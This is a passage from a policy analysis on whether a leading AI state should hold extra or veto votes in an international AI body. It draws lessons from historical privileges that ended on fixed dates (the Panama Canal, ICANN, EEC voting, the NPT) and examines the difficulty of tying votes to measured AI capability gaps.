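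The most important consideration is probably whether the United States would stay involved. In October Bessent warned that the IMF must speak up about other countries' trade-distorting policies "or risk being sidelined". His warning was about policy rather than votes, but the US government might well respond the same way to losing its veto. Without American money, an IMF with a fairer distribution of votes could be less useful to the countries that gained votes.

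These arguments support a slow decline better than an indefinite delay. The creditors' case for control weakens as other countries become able to pay more, and the members could raise China's quota in steps to avoid a sudden shift of power. The veto has also made funding less stable, since the 2023 increase would have given the IMF more permanent resources without taking any votes from the United States. Delay also damages the IMF's legitimacy, as the developing countries of the Group of 24 complained after the sixteenth review.

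The argument from creditor confidence would apply only partly to an AI body. It fits a joint project for which the leader supplies most of the money or computing power. It is much weaker for a body that sets limits on training, where the leader contributes mainly by obeying the rules. In that case, almost the only reason for patience is the danger that the leader will leave.

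## Privileges that end on a fixed date

A fixed end date should be harder to evade than the IMF's reviews. Governments have set such dates in several fields, with mixed results.

The four cases in the table are useful to compare because they are well documented and turned out differently. But four selected cases cannot show how often states keep such promises.

| Case | Privilege | End date | If nobody acted | What happened |
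|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panama Canal | US control of the canal | 31 December 1999 | Panama took over | Panama took over on time |
| Internet addressing | US approval of changes to the internet's master list of domains | 30 September 2000 | US approval continued | The United States gave up its role in October 2016 |
| European Economic Community (EEC) | Each member's veto over many farm and trade decisions | 1 January 1966 | Majority voting began | The rule changed on time, but members seldom used it |
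| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | Five states' exemption from the treaty's ban on having nuclear weapons | A conference in 1995 | Unclear | The members extended the treaty indefinitely |

### The Panama Canal

A 1903 convention gave the United States permanent control of the Panama Canal and the land beside it. Its replacement, the *Panama Canal Treaty of 1977*, took effect in October 1979 and was set to expire at noon, Panama time, on 31 December 1999.

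The United States kept its majority until the treaty's last day, with five of the nine seats on the board that supervised the agency running the Panama Canal. Panama regained jurisdiction over the Canal Zone as soon as the treaty took effect, although American police and courts kept some powers there for thirty months. The work passed to Panamanians in stages. The agency had to prefer qualified Panamanians when hiring and train others for skilled jobs. Within five years it had to cut the number of Americans kept on from the old canal company by at least a fifth. Until the end of 1989 the administrator was American and the deputy Panamanian, and from 1 January 1990 the treaty required the reverse.

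Panama therefore had ten years' experience of running the canal under American supervision before it took over. It also set up its own canal authority in 1997, two years before the transfer. The United States had to hand over the canal in working order and free of debt, and received no payment for it.

The US Senate approved the treaty in 1978 by 68 to 32, one vote more than the required two-thirds, and the transfer in 1999 needed no further vote. Some American politicians still objected as the date approached. Trent Lott, the Senate majority leader, complained in 1999 that a Hong Kong company was running ports at both ends of the canal. But to keep control lawfully, the United States would have needed a new treaty with Panama, which had no reason to sign one.

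The schedule had already survived an American invasion. Troops entered Panama on 20 December 1989 to remove its ruler, Manuel Noriega, twelve days before the administrator's job was due to change hands, but a Panamanian still became acting administrator on 1 January. The invasion had just brought a friendly government to power, so this is weaker evidence of good faith than it looks.

The United States also kept the protection it cared about most. A separate treaty requires both countries to keep the canal permanently neutral, even after their other treaties end. American warships have the right to pass through quickly, and the Senate added a condition allowing the United States to use force if the canal is closed. By 1999 the largest American aircraft carriers were too wide for the locks, so day-to-day control of the canal had lost some of its military value.

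The United States handed over the canal on schedule, but the dispute returned a quarter of a century later. In his inaugural address in January 2025, President Trump said that China was operating the canal and that the United States was taking it back. Panama denied that China ran it. Over the next few months Panama announced that it would leave China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme, and agreed to let American troops train at Panamanian bases. In January 2026 its Supreme Court struck down the Hong Kong company's port concession, and the government took over the two ports the following month. By early 2026 the United States had gained a good deal around the canal, though Panama still ran it. A powerful state can try to reclaim a privilege long after it has expired, and may gain something even if it doesn't get the privilege back.

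### Internet addressing, sixteen years late

The domain name system translates internet names into the numbers computers use to find each other. The root zone file, at the top of the system, is the master list of endings such as .com, .org and the two-letter country codes. Until 2016, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, had to approve changes to this list.

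The United States had this role because its government had paid for much of the early internet. In NTIA's *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998), the government announced that a new non-profit corporation would take over. That corporation became the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), based in California.

An earlier draft of the policy had promised that American oversight would end "in no event later than September 30, 2000". The final version kept this as an "outside" date, but only if the new corporation was "established and operationally stable". The policy had no force of law, and no other government was a party to it. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found in July 2000 that the Commerce Department already planned to extend its agreements if the work was unfinished.

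The table lists the postponements. Until 2009, the dates came from an agreement under which ICANN prepared to take over. The last date came from a separate contract under which ICANN maintained the internet's central records.

| Decision | New end date | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | September 2001 | Five groups of tasks remained |
| 2001 | September 2002 | The tasks were still unfinished |
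| September 2002 | September 2003 | ICANN's progress was slow and there was no obvious alternative |
| September 2003 | September 2006 | The transition needed more time |
| September 2006 | September 2009 | A new agreement required more work on accountability |
| August 2015 | September 2016 | The plan for replacing American oversight was not ready |

At the first postponement, ICANN's president said "the end is in sight" and expected no more extensions (ICANN 2000). The same deal let the US government extend the record-keeping contract by up to six months without ICANN's consent.

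ICANN was unprepared. In *Internet Management*, Guerrero (2002) told the Senate on GAO's behalf that ICANN had signed agreements with only two of roughly 240 operators of country domains. It had none with the operators of the root servers, the thirteen computers central to the domain name system. A report on making those servers more secure was due in September 2000 but was still unfinished in May 2002.

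But the Commerce Department alone decided when ICANN was ready, and Guerrero also found that it had published no written assessment since mid-1999. The department could change what counted as ready, and did so when it shortened the list of tasks in 2000 and when it revised and lengthened the list in 2002. NTIA's *Statement Regarding Extension of Memorandum of Understanding with ICANN* (2002) called ICANN's progress disappointing and warned that an abrupt change could endanger the internet's stability. Both points were reasonable, but a government that wanted to keep its role could make them every year, and the agreement gave nobody else the power to overrule the department.

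The 2003 extension was for three years (Mark, 2003, *Commerce Grants ICANN Another Three Years*). Before it expired, the United States stopped promising to withdraw. In NTIA's *U.S. Principles on the Internet's Domain Name and Addressing System* (2005), the government said it would "maintain its historic role" in authorising changes to the root zone file. Internet News' *U.S. To Keep Control of Internet DNS* described this as keeping a veto that earlier pledges would have ended.

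The US privilege appeared to end in 2009, when the United States let the transition agreement lapse and handed its reviews of ICANN to panels drawn from governments, companies and other users. According to NTIA (2009), this completed the transition of technical management. But the United States kept its veto, which rested on the record-keeping contract and on another agreement with Verisign, the company that maintained the root zone file. Intellectual Property Watch reported this under the headline *Global Oversight for ICANN, US Role in Core Infrastructure Unchanged* (2009). An end date is of little use to other states if it applies to a document that does not grant the privilege.

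### What made the transfer acceptable

Keeping the veto became politically harder for the United States in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed how widely it monitored the internet. That October the main technical organisations, including ICANN, met in Uruguay. In a statement reproduced in LACNIC's *Montevideo Statement on the Future of Internet Cooperation*, they called for faster globalisation of ICANN's functions, with all governments on an equal footing. The Benton Institute's *'Core Internet institutions' snub US government* reports that the internet scholar Milton Mueller read this as a rejection of American oversight and attributed it to Snowden's revelations.

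Supporters of the transfer also made a strategic argument. The United States opposed giving governments more control over the internet, and its own special role made that position hard to defend (Congressional Research Service, *The Future of Internet Governance*, 2016).

In March 2014 the government announced that it intended to give up its role on certain conditions. The successor plan had to keep the internet secure and open, satisfy the system's customers, and let companies, engineers and other users continue to make decisions alongside governments. NTIA would reject any plan that put governments or an intergovernmental organisation in charge. The United States could therefore give up its veto without passing it to China, Russia or the United Nations.

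Users and technical groups then spent two years designing controls on ICANN. Their plan created a body, the Empowered Community, that could reject ICANN's budget or remove its whole board. Changes to ICANN's most important bylaws would need approval from both three-quarters of the board and the Empowered Community. ICANN would stay under Californian law, and the US government would keep its seat on the committee through which governments advise ICANN. The plan also limited governments' collective influence. The board would have to give special weight to the committee's advice only if no government formally objected to it, and could still reject that advice with a 60% vote.

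The veto had little practical value by then. According to the Congressional Research Service, NTIA had never refused a change that ICANN requested. Some members of Congress still valued the veto as a safeguard in case ICANN went bankrupt or came under a hostile government's control, which explains much of the opposition in 2016.

By then the default had also changed, and the record-keeping contract would expire on 30 September 2016 unless NTIA extended it, to September 2019 at the latest. NTIA no longer wanted to extend it, so opponents needed Congress or a court to act.

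Congress had already delayed the transfer by controlling money. Its budgets for 2015 and 2016 forbade NTIA to spend any of its funding on giving up its role. But the 2016 ban contained a sunset clause of its own, since it "shall not apply in fiscal year 2017", as CircleID's *FY16 Approp Act Extends IANA Transition Freeze Without DOTCOM Act* (2015) quotes it. That fiscal year began on 1 October 2016, the day after the contract was due to end. A House committee voted to renew the ban, and Senator Ted Cruz introduced a bill to prohibit any transfer that Congress had not authorised. Neither measure became law, and the temporary budget that Congress passed that autumn left the ban out, according to Congressional Research Service's *Should the U.S. Relinquish Its Authority Over the Internet Domain Name System?*

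The opponents' legal arguments failed as well. The US Constitution gives Congress control over government property, but GAO's *Department of Commerce--Property Implications of Proposed Transition of U.S. Government Oversight* (2016) concluded that the root zone file was unlikely to be government property. Four states sued on 28 September to delay the transfer, but a federal court in Texas refused to stop it. The contract expired on 1 October, as *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract* (Strickling 2016) announced.

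By then ICANN and Verisign had spent 90 days running a version of the system that didn't require American approval alongside the existing one. On 20 October the US government stopped requiring Verisign to seek its permission, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016). This ended the veto sixteen years and twenty days after the original date.

### Majority voting in the EEC

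The Treaty of Rome, which six countries signed in 1957 to create the EEC, allowed twelve years for building a common market, in three stages of four years. During the first two stages, many decisions on agriculture and trade needed a unanimous vote in the Council of Ministers, where the governments met, so any member could veto them. From the start of the third stage, on 1 January 1966, these decisions would need only a qualified majority. All the members would lose the same privilege at once, so this case has no single leading state.

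The default rule strongly favoured the change. Under Article 8 of the treaty, the third stage would begin automatically unless the Commission, the EEC's executive, proposed a delay and all six governments agreed. The move from the first stage to the second had required a Council decision, and France used that requirement in January 1962 to secure an agreement on farm policy.

France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each in the Council, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. Decisions on a Commission proposal needed 12 of the 17 votes. The other five members had 13 between them, so from 1966 they could outvote France. France would need an ally with at least two votes to block a proposal.

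The crisis began six months before the deadline, with an argument over money. The Commission proposed that the EEC should have its own revenue and that the European Parliament should have more say over the budget. France wanted the farm subsidies in the package but objected to the rest. When the talks failed on the night of 30 June 1965, France recalled its ambassador to the EEC and stopped attending the Council. In September President Charles de Gaulle made clear that he also objected to the coming change in voting.

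This "empty chair" policy lasted seven months. It gave France bargaining power because the other members did not want an EEC without France, but it also upset French farmers, who depended on the common farm policy. Their discontent helped force de Gaulle into a runoff in the December presidential election, which he won. The other five governments kept meeting and refused to rewrite the treaty.

The six governments settled the dispute in Luxembourg at the end of January 1966, after the third stage had already begun. Under the Luxembourg Compromise, when a majority vote would affect a member's "very important interests", the Council would try for a reasonable time to find a solution everyone could accept. France added that in such cases discussion must continue until the vote was unanimous. The other five did not accept this, so all six recorded that they disagreed about what should happen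 if the discussion failed, and went back to work.

France gained nothing legally, because the compromise did not amend the treaty, which still provided for majority voting. In practice, governments avoided outvoting one another on important matters for most of the next two decades. Some other governments evidently found the veto convenient too. West Germany, which had opposed the French boycott, claimed a vital interest in 1985 to block a cut in cereal prices.

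The informal veto was less secure than the old legal one. In May 1982 Britain invoked the compromise to hold up an increase in farm prices, and most of the other members, tired of the delay, outvoted it. The legal veto had ended in 1966, as the original treaty provided, but majority voting became routine only roughly twenty years later, after the Single European Act, an amending treaty that took effect in 1987, extended it to most of the rules needed for a single market.

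### The NPT's 25 years

The NPT, in force since March 1970, divides its members into two classes. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had tested nuclear weapons before 1967, so the treaty does not forbid them to have such weapons. All other members promise never to acquire any and to accept inspections. In return, they have a right to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

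The United States and the Soviet Union originally proposed that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty last indefinitely. Italy and other states without nuclear weapons did not want to bind themselves permanently to an unequal arrangement, so the negotiators settled on an initial 25 years. Article X required a conference after that period to decide, by a majority of all the members, whether the treaty should continue indefinitely or "for an additional fixed period or periods".

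Expiry was not one of those options. If no proposal had won a majority, lawyers would have had to argue over whether the treaty was still in force. The end date applied to the whole treaty. States without nuclear weapons could not vote to end the five powers' exemption and keep the rest of the treaty, because amendments need the approval of all five.

This weakened their bargaining position considerably. For most states, the treaty's main benefit is that their neighbours have also promised not to build nuclear weapons. Letting it lapse would have freed those neighbours from that promise, while the five powers kept their arsenals. Ending the treaty would therefore have hurt mostly the states threatening to end it, although the five would also have lost something they valued.

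The conference met in New York in April and May 1995. The treaty had 178 members, so a majority was 90, and more than 100 sponsored a Canadian proposal for indefinite extension. Indonesia and several other non-aligned states preferred a series of 25-year periods, which would have preserved regular opportunities to bargain. The conference's president, Jayantha Dhanapala of Sri Lanka, wanted to avoid a divisive ballot, so the members adopted the indefinite extension without a vote, as part of a package that drew heavily on South African ideas.

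States without nuclear weapons gained several promises:

- a stronger system of review conferences every five years, with preparatory meetings in between
- a treaty banning all nuclear tests, which negotiators were to complete by 1996
- early talks on ending the production of nuclear material for weapons
- "systematic and progressive efforts" by the five powers to reduce their arsenals
- support for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which mattered most to the Arab states

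They also gained certainty that the ban on new nuclear states would not expire. In exchange, they gave up the only scheduled occasion when the five powers needed a majority of them to agree.

The promises have had a mixed record. Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. Talks on nuclear material have not produced a treaty, and the Middle East has no such zone. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000 in 2025, but the decline began before the extension and came mostly from agreements and decisions in Washington and Moscow.

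Rejecting the extension could have led to more nuclear states, which most members feared more than inequality, so the extension was not simply a bad bargain. But the members without nuclear weapons gave up their leverage permanently in 1995, while most of what they received depended on later action by the five powers.

### Founders' votes in companies

Company founders often hold shares with extra votes. Some companies use a calendar sunset, which ends the extra votes after a set number of years. Groupon, an American discount-voucher company, sold shares to the public in 2011 with a five-year limit, and its founders' special shares became ordinary ones on schedule in October 2016. An ownership-based sunset takes effect only when the founders' stake falls below a set level, so they can keep their votes by not selling. If their shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, the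 founders have a majority until their stake falls to one-eleventh of the company, or 9.1%, so a 5% trigger would take effect only after they had already lost it. Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel found in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers* (2019) that a substantial majority of the American companies they examined would let a controller keep control with less than 10% of the equity. The benefits of founder control also seem to fade. Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste found in *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (2018) that companies with unequal votes were worth more than similar companies when they first sold shares, but that this advantage disappeared within about six to nine years. Robert Jackson, then a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, reported in *Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2018) that, seven or more years after listing, companies with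 permanent extra votes traded at a significant discount to those with sunset clauses. The clauses may not have caused this difference, because founders who accept an end date may run better companies anyway.

### Why some dates held

Privileges ended on schedule more reliably when ending them did not require another vote. In Panama in 1999, and in internet addressing in 2016, politicians who wanted to keep American control needed a new treaty or law and did not get one. Between 2000 and 2014, by contrast, the Commerce Department could keep its role by finding that ICANN was not ready. The United States had a similar advantage during INTELSAT's interim period, and would have one under the draft AGI treaty, which sets a deadline but no rule for what happens if it is missed.

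Automatic expiry was not enough in the EEC. The treaty gave France no lawful way to postpone majority voting alone, so France stopped attending meetings. Any member that the others badly need can do the same. No court could make de Gaulle's ministers come to Brussels or make the other five members willing to outvote them, whereas a court can enforce Groupon's clause against its founders.

The two American cases also differed in whether the transfer depended on the successor being ready. The Panama treaty required the United States to train its replacement by certain dates, but the transfer would go ahead even if the training went badly. With ICANN, the replacement had to satisfy the United States before it would give up its role. An AI treaty could follow Panama by moving staff and operations out of the leader's control well before its votes expire. That would be harder than training canal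 pilots, because the leader would probably regard much of the necessary knowledge as secret. If the privilege ends only when a successor is ready, the drafters could at least fix the list of tasks in advance and let someone other than the leader judge whether they have been completed.

How much the holder still valued the privilege on its last day may explain more than either of these. In both cases where the United States left, it gave up something it had less use for and kept some protection afterwards. No rival state took its place, since the canal went to Panama and the root zone file to a Californian non-profit. Votes that a leading AI state gave up, by contrast, would go partly to its rivals. France still cared a great deal about farm policy in 1966, and it kept much of its veto in practice. The five nuclear powers still cared about their weapons in 1995, and they obtained a permanent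 treaty.

These explanations are hard to separate because Panama had automatic expiry, a trained successor and a canal of declining military value. Of the four cases, only the EEC had a privilege that expired automatically while its holder still badly wanted it. A single case is weak evidence, but this one is probably the closest match for a leader whose AI advantage has grown by the time its veto is due to end.

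That gives drafters a reason to choose an early date, before the veto becomes more valuable, though the leader would prefer a later one. Drafters could also let the leader keep a narrow protection permanently, as the United States kept its warships' right to use the canal, so that the leader has less reason to fight for the rest.

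## Tying votes to measured AI capabilities

Drafters could tie the leader's votes to the size of its lead in AI capabilities instead of choosing an end date. The votes would then fall as other states catch up. INTELSAT similarly tied members' votes to their use of its satellites, but an AI lead is much harder to measure than telephone traffic.

### The parts of the rule

A capability-linked rule needs an indicator, such as how many months ahead the leading state is, and a formula that turns it into votes. The treaty must also name a body to take the measurements, set the interval between calculations, and let members appeal against a figure they think is wrong. If the drafters leave any of this open, members will have to settle it later, when they know whom each choice favours.

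The following formula is an invented illustration, and no known proposal contains it. The leader gets 20% of the votes plus two percentage points for each month of its lead, up to a maximum of 40%. If L is the lead in months, the leader's vote share is

v = min(40, 20 + 2L).

Under a two-thirds threshold, the leader has a veto when it holds more than a third of the votes, which happens when L is above 6.67 months.

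| Lead | Leader's vote share | Veto under a two-thirds threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 20% | No |
| 3 months | 26% | No |
| 6 months | 32% | No |
| 7 months | 34% | Yes |
| 10 months or more | 40% | Yes |

An increase in the lead from six months to seven matters far more than any other one-month increase. From seven months to ten, the leader gains six percentage points of the vote but no new power to block decisions. The lead therefore has to be measured to within a week or two when it is near the blocking threshold.

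### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single capabilities index. By that index, American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The formula requires a comparison between states like this one, but an average over several years is a poor guide to the gap today.

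Many other figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

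The two comparisons are not interchangeable, because Ergo's lag is between two groups of American companies. The figure for Kimi is more useful. An American model, Claude Fable 5.1, was the first to reach Kimi's score, so China's public models were at most about three months behind on that index. The gap would be smaller if China had a better closed model.

The leader's share also depends on the date of the calculation. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Under the formula, the leader's share would have risen from 24.2% to 26.1% in a month for that reason alone. The swings are much larger over longer periods. yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that the gap between open and closed models peaked at 9.8 months, around the release of DeepSeek V3 in December 2024,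 and later fell as low as 2.2 months. The leader's share would be 39.6% at the peak and 24.4% at the low. Averaging over a year or two would smooth out these swings, but the votes would then be slower to reflect real changes in the gap.

Some comparisons between states express the AI gap as a percentage. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost closed. The top American model led by only 2.7% in March, according to Business Today (2026). *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts put the gap at 6% in June. In October, the Chinese state newspaper China Daily put it at around 3% and called that the lowest on record (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), although Stanford's March figure was lower.

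A percentage gap in test scores doesn't show how long a rival would need to close it, so the formula can't use these figures directly. The sources also disagree on the more basic question of who is ahead. Stanford found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI has the United States ahead throughout. The treaty would have to specify whether the extra votes belong to the United States by name or to whichever state is ahead. On Stanford's account, the second version would have moved the votes back and forth.

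### One formula, several answers

The result also depends on which abilities the tests cover. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found a longer lag in cybersecurity than Epoch AI's general index shows. Dario Amodei estimated in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), though he is not a neutral judge because he heads Anthropic, an American AI company.

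Whether developers can see the tests in advance may matter even more. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on those with private questions.

| Measurement | What it compares | Lead in months | Leader's votes | Veto? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Open and closed models | 3.1 | 26% | No |
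| Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 | 28% | No |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Open and closed models | 4–6 | 28–32% | No |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Open and closed models | 8–10 | 36–40% | Yes |
| Barry, cybersecurity | Open and closed models | 6–7 | 32–34% | Only near the top of the range |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | The United States and China | 7 | 34% | Yes |
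| Amodei's estimate, cybersecurity | The United States and China | 6–12 | 32–40% | In most of the range |

A single index can also give both answers, depending on how the lag is calculated. Epoch AI found that open models trail closed ones by four months, which corresponds to an average of eight points on its index. According to Epoch AI, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points take 6.9 months, which would give the leader 33.7% of the votes and a veto. Counting back to the date when a closed model reached the same score gives a lag of four months, which would give the leader 28% and no veto. The results probably differ because scores rose faster in 2026 than the long-run trend. Both methods are reasonable, so the drafters would have to choose one and write it into the treaty.

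No index will stay useful for the life of the treaty, because models eventually answer nearly all the test questions correctly. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by using different benchmarks for each era and setting the era's best result to 100. That works for a history of the field, but in a treaty, every choice of new benchmarks would also be a decision about how votes are distributed.

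### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluator METR estimates horizons from tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours.

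Hours have a plainer meaning than index points, and they convert into months. If horizons double every D months, a leader whose models handle tasks r times as long as its rival's is ahead by

L = D × log₂(r).

Suppose r is 3, so the leader's models can do three-hour tasks when the rival's can do one-hour tasks. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the lead is 5.7 months, which gives the leader 31.4% of the votes and no veto. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, the lead is 8.7 months, which gives the leader 37.4% of the votes and a veto.

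The estimates are also imprecise for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to test them. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that one model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours in March, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the latest doubling time, that interval covers 13 months of progress, or 26 points of the vote. The error in comparing two models should be smaller, because both attempt the same tasks, but it could easily exceed the few weeks that the formula can tolerate.

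METR sometimes revises its estimates. When it introduced a new version of its test in January, it more than doubled the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models (METR, 2026). In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements, according to the log in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If votes depended on those numbers, either revision could have given the leader a veto or taken one away. A treaty could apply corrections only from the next calculation onward, so that nobody could reopen old decisions.

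METR also rates models, not states, and does not promise to cover all the best models. A treaty body would have to find each state's strongest model before it could compare the states.

### Chips, customers and money

Computing power is easier to measure than capability because large data centres are hard to hide. But a state with most of the hardware need not have a proportionate lead in capability. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reported that Chinese developers were catching up despite having less computing power, partly by using it more efficiently. If votes followed computing power, the United States could therefore keep most of its votes after losing most of its lead. The drafters would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in another country counts for its owner or its host. Every state would also have a reason to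 build more computing power, even though the body awarding the votes might be trying to limit training.

Use of AI services looks closest to INTELSAT's indicator. It could mean the number of customers in each country, which would favour large populations, or the number of customers each country's companies have, which would favour the leader. Both counts would miss people who run open-weight models on their own machines without paying anyone. One investor told Axios that such models might eventually handle 95% of companies' queries. A government could also inflate its figures by having its agencies send millions of pointless requests to a domestic company.

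Votes could be tied to financial contributions, which are the easiest quantity to audit. This suits a joint project that needs capital, as INTELSAT did, and it makes the leader pay for its votes. But contributions measure willingness to pay, so a rich leader could keep its share of the votes after losing its technical lead. In a body that sets safety limits, members would in effect be buying the right to decide what others may train.

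Of the possible indicators, the state's lead in months best fits the purpose of the privilege but is the hardest to measure well. Votes based on computing power or contributions would be steadier, and members could check them, but the votes might not fall when the lead shrank.

### Reasons to misreport

Under the formula, the leader gains votes by appearing further ahead, and its rivals reduce the leader's votes by appearing close behind. Each side would have ways to influence the measured gap.

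The leader's best models may be private, and Raschka notes that AI companies may have reached his scores earlier with models they had not released. On his figures, the leader is 3.1 months ahead and needs a lead of 6.7 months for a veto. It could make up the difference by showing that one of its companies had a private model at Kimi's level about three and a half months before Fable 5.1 came out. Rivals could respond with unreleased models of their own, and the measuring body would have to examine the companies' internal records to judge either claim.

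Confidentiality would make it hard to tie votes to measured AI capabilities. Anthropic gave METR access to internal evidence for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. A treaty body under the same restrictions would have to ask China to accept an American veto without seeing most of the evidence for it.

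The leader may also have reasons to hide its strength. If the same measurement triggered inspections or limits on training, the leader might prefer fewer votes and less attention. Rivals could understate their own abilities for military reasons, which would unintentionally give the leader more votes.

The leader could widen the gap without making any progress, by keeping its technology from spreading. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate China's homegrown capabilities from those it gets from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Stopping this flow would increase the measured lead. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressures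 that include American export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Under the formula, a rise in the lead from three months to nine would increase the leader's share of the votes from 26% to 38%. The leader might have good security reasons for such controls, but it would still gain votes by imposing them.

Rivals can train their models to do well on the tests. Open models lag by longer on private benchmarks, as one would expect if their developers did this, although the private tests may simply cover harder skills. Developers can also choose which test results to publish. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) notes that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, the model beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot reported. Artificial Analysis nevertheless ranked Kimi K3 lower. To limit both practices, the measuring body could write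 new questions for each calculation, keep them secret and run the tests itself.

INTELSAT had much less trouble with members exaggerating their use, because it billed them for that use and normally required those whose use rose to buy a larger share of the system. A member that exaggerated would therefore have paid twice, whereas a state can exaggerate its AI capabilities at almost no expense.

Drafters could try to restore that cost by dividing the body's expenses in proportion to votes. In an agency with an annual budget of $500 million, going from 26% to 34% of the votes would cost the leader $40 million a year, which is very little for a state with a large AI industry to pay for a veto. A more demanding duty might work better, such as requiring a state that wants votes for a seven-month lead to submit the models that prove it for inspection. This would discourage empty claims, though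 it would also give the leader another reason to keep its best systems secret.

### Seats for the most advanced states

International organisations have previously rewarded technical and industrial strength with seats rather than extra votes. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a 35-member Board of Governors. Each year the outgoing board designates the ten members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy". If any of the IAEA's eight world regions has no member among the ten, the board adds the most advanced member from that region. The conference of all members elects the rest. Every governor has one vote, so a technical lead brings a nearly permanent seat but no extra votes.

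The IAEA's statute does not define "most advanced" or provide a formula for it. The board decides, and in practice it has redesignated the same leading states year after year. Members made room for newcomers by adding seats, so no established power had to give up its place. The number of states designated as most advanced rose from five at the start to nine in 1973 and ten in 1989, after China had joined.

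South Africa produced uranium and was developing its own enrichment technology, and it held the seat for Africa's most advanced member on the International Atomic Energy Agency's board until 1977. The board then designated Egypt instead because of opposition to apartheid rather than a change in the two countries' nuclear technology. Many governments thought this was right, but the case shows that a board free to judge capability can also decide on other grounds. For that reason, a leading AI state and its opponents would each want to prevent the other from controlling how capability is measured.

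The International Labour Organization (ILO), founded in 1919, reserved eight of the twelve government seats on its first governing body for states "of chief industrial importance". India protested at being left off the original list. It had many industrial workers but few relative to its population, so its rank depended on which figures were used. The Council of the League of Nations, which had authority over such disputes, included India and Canada among the eight in 1922.

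Ten states now hold these seats: Brazil, China, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. South Korea manufactures more than several of them but has no such seat. In 1986 the members adopted an amendment that would abolish the reserved seats, but at least five of the ten states must ratify it. More than 35 years later it had not taken effect.

The ILO's appeal procedure is a better model than its list. An impartial committee examines any question about which states qualify, the governing body decides, and a member that disagrees can appeal to the full conference. The decision applies during the appeal. If an AI body adopted the same rule, the leading state could not keep its old votes just by disputing every new measurement.

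Ranking states is easier than measuring the gaps between them, which helps explain why both organisations could manage without a precise formula. But a ranking would do little to shrink a privilege gradually, because a state with only a one-month lead would still rank first and keep the full privilege.

### If the lead grows

Under a capability-linked rule, the leading state loses votes only if its AI lead narrows, and that lead may grow. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI helping with the research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The lead will grow if AI speeds up the leading state's research more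 than it speeds up its rivals' research.

Months of lead would register this late. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and suddenly doubles its rate of progress, while its rival continues at the old rate. For the next six months, the rival only reaches levels that the leader passed before it accelerated, so the measured lead stays at six months. After t months, once t is above six, the lead is

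L = (t + 6) / 2.

It reaches nine months after a year and 15 months after two years. The leader would have 32% of the votes for the first six months, get a veto after just over seven months, and reach the 40% maximum after 14. During those first six months, the formula would not reflect an acceleration that both sides might consider decisive.

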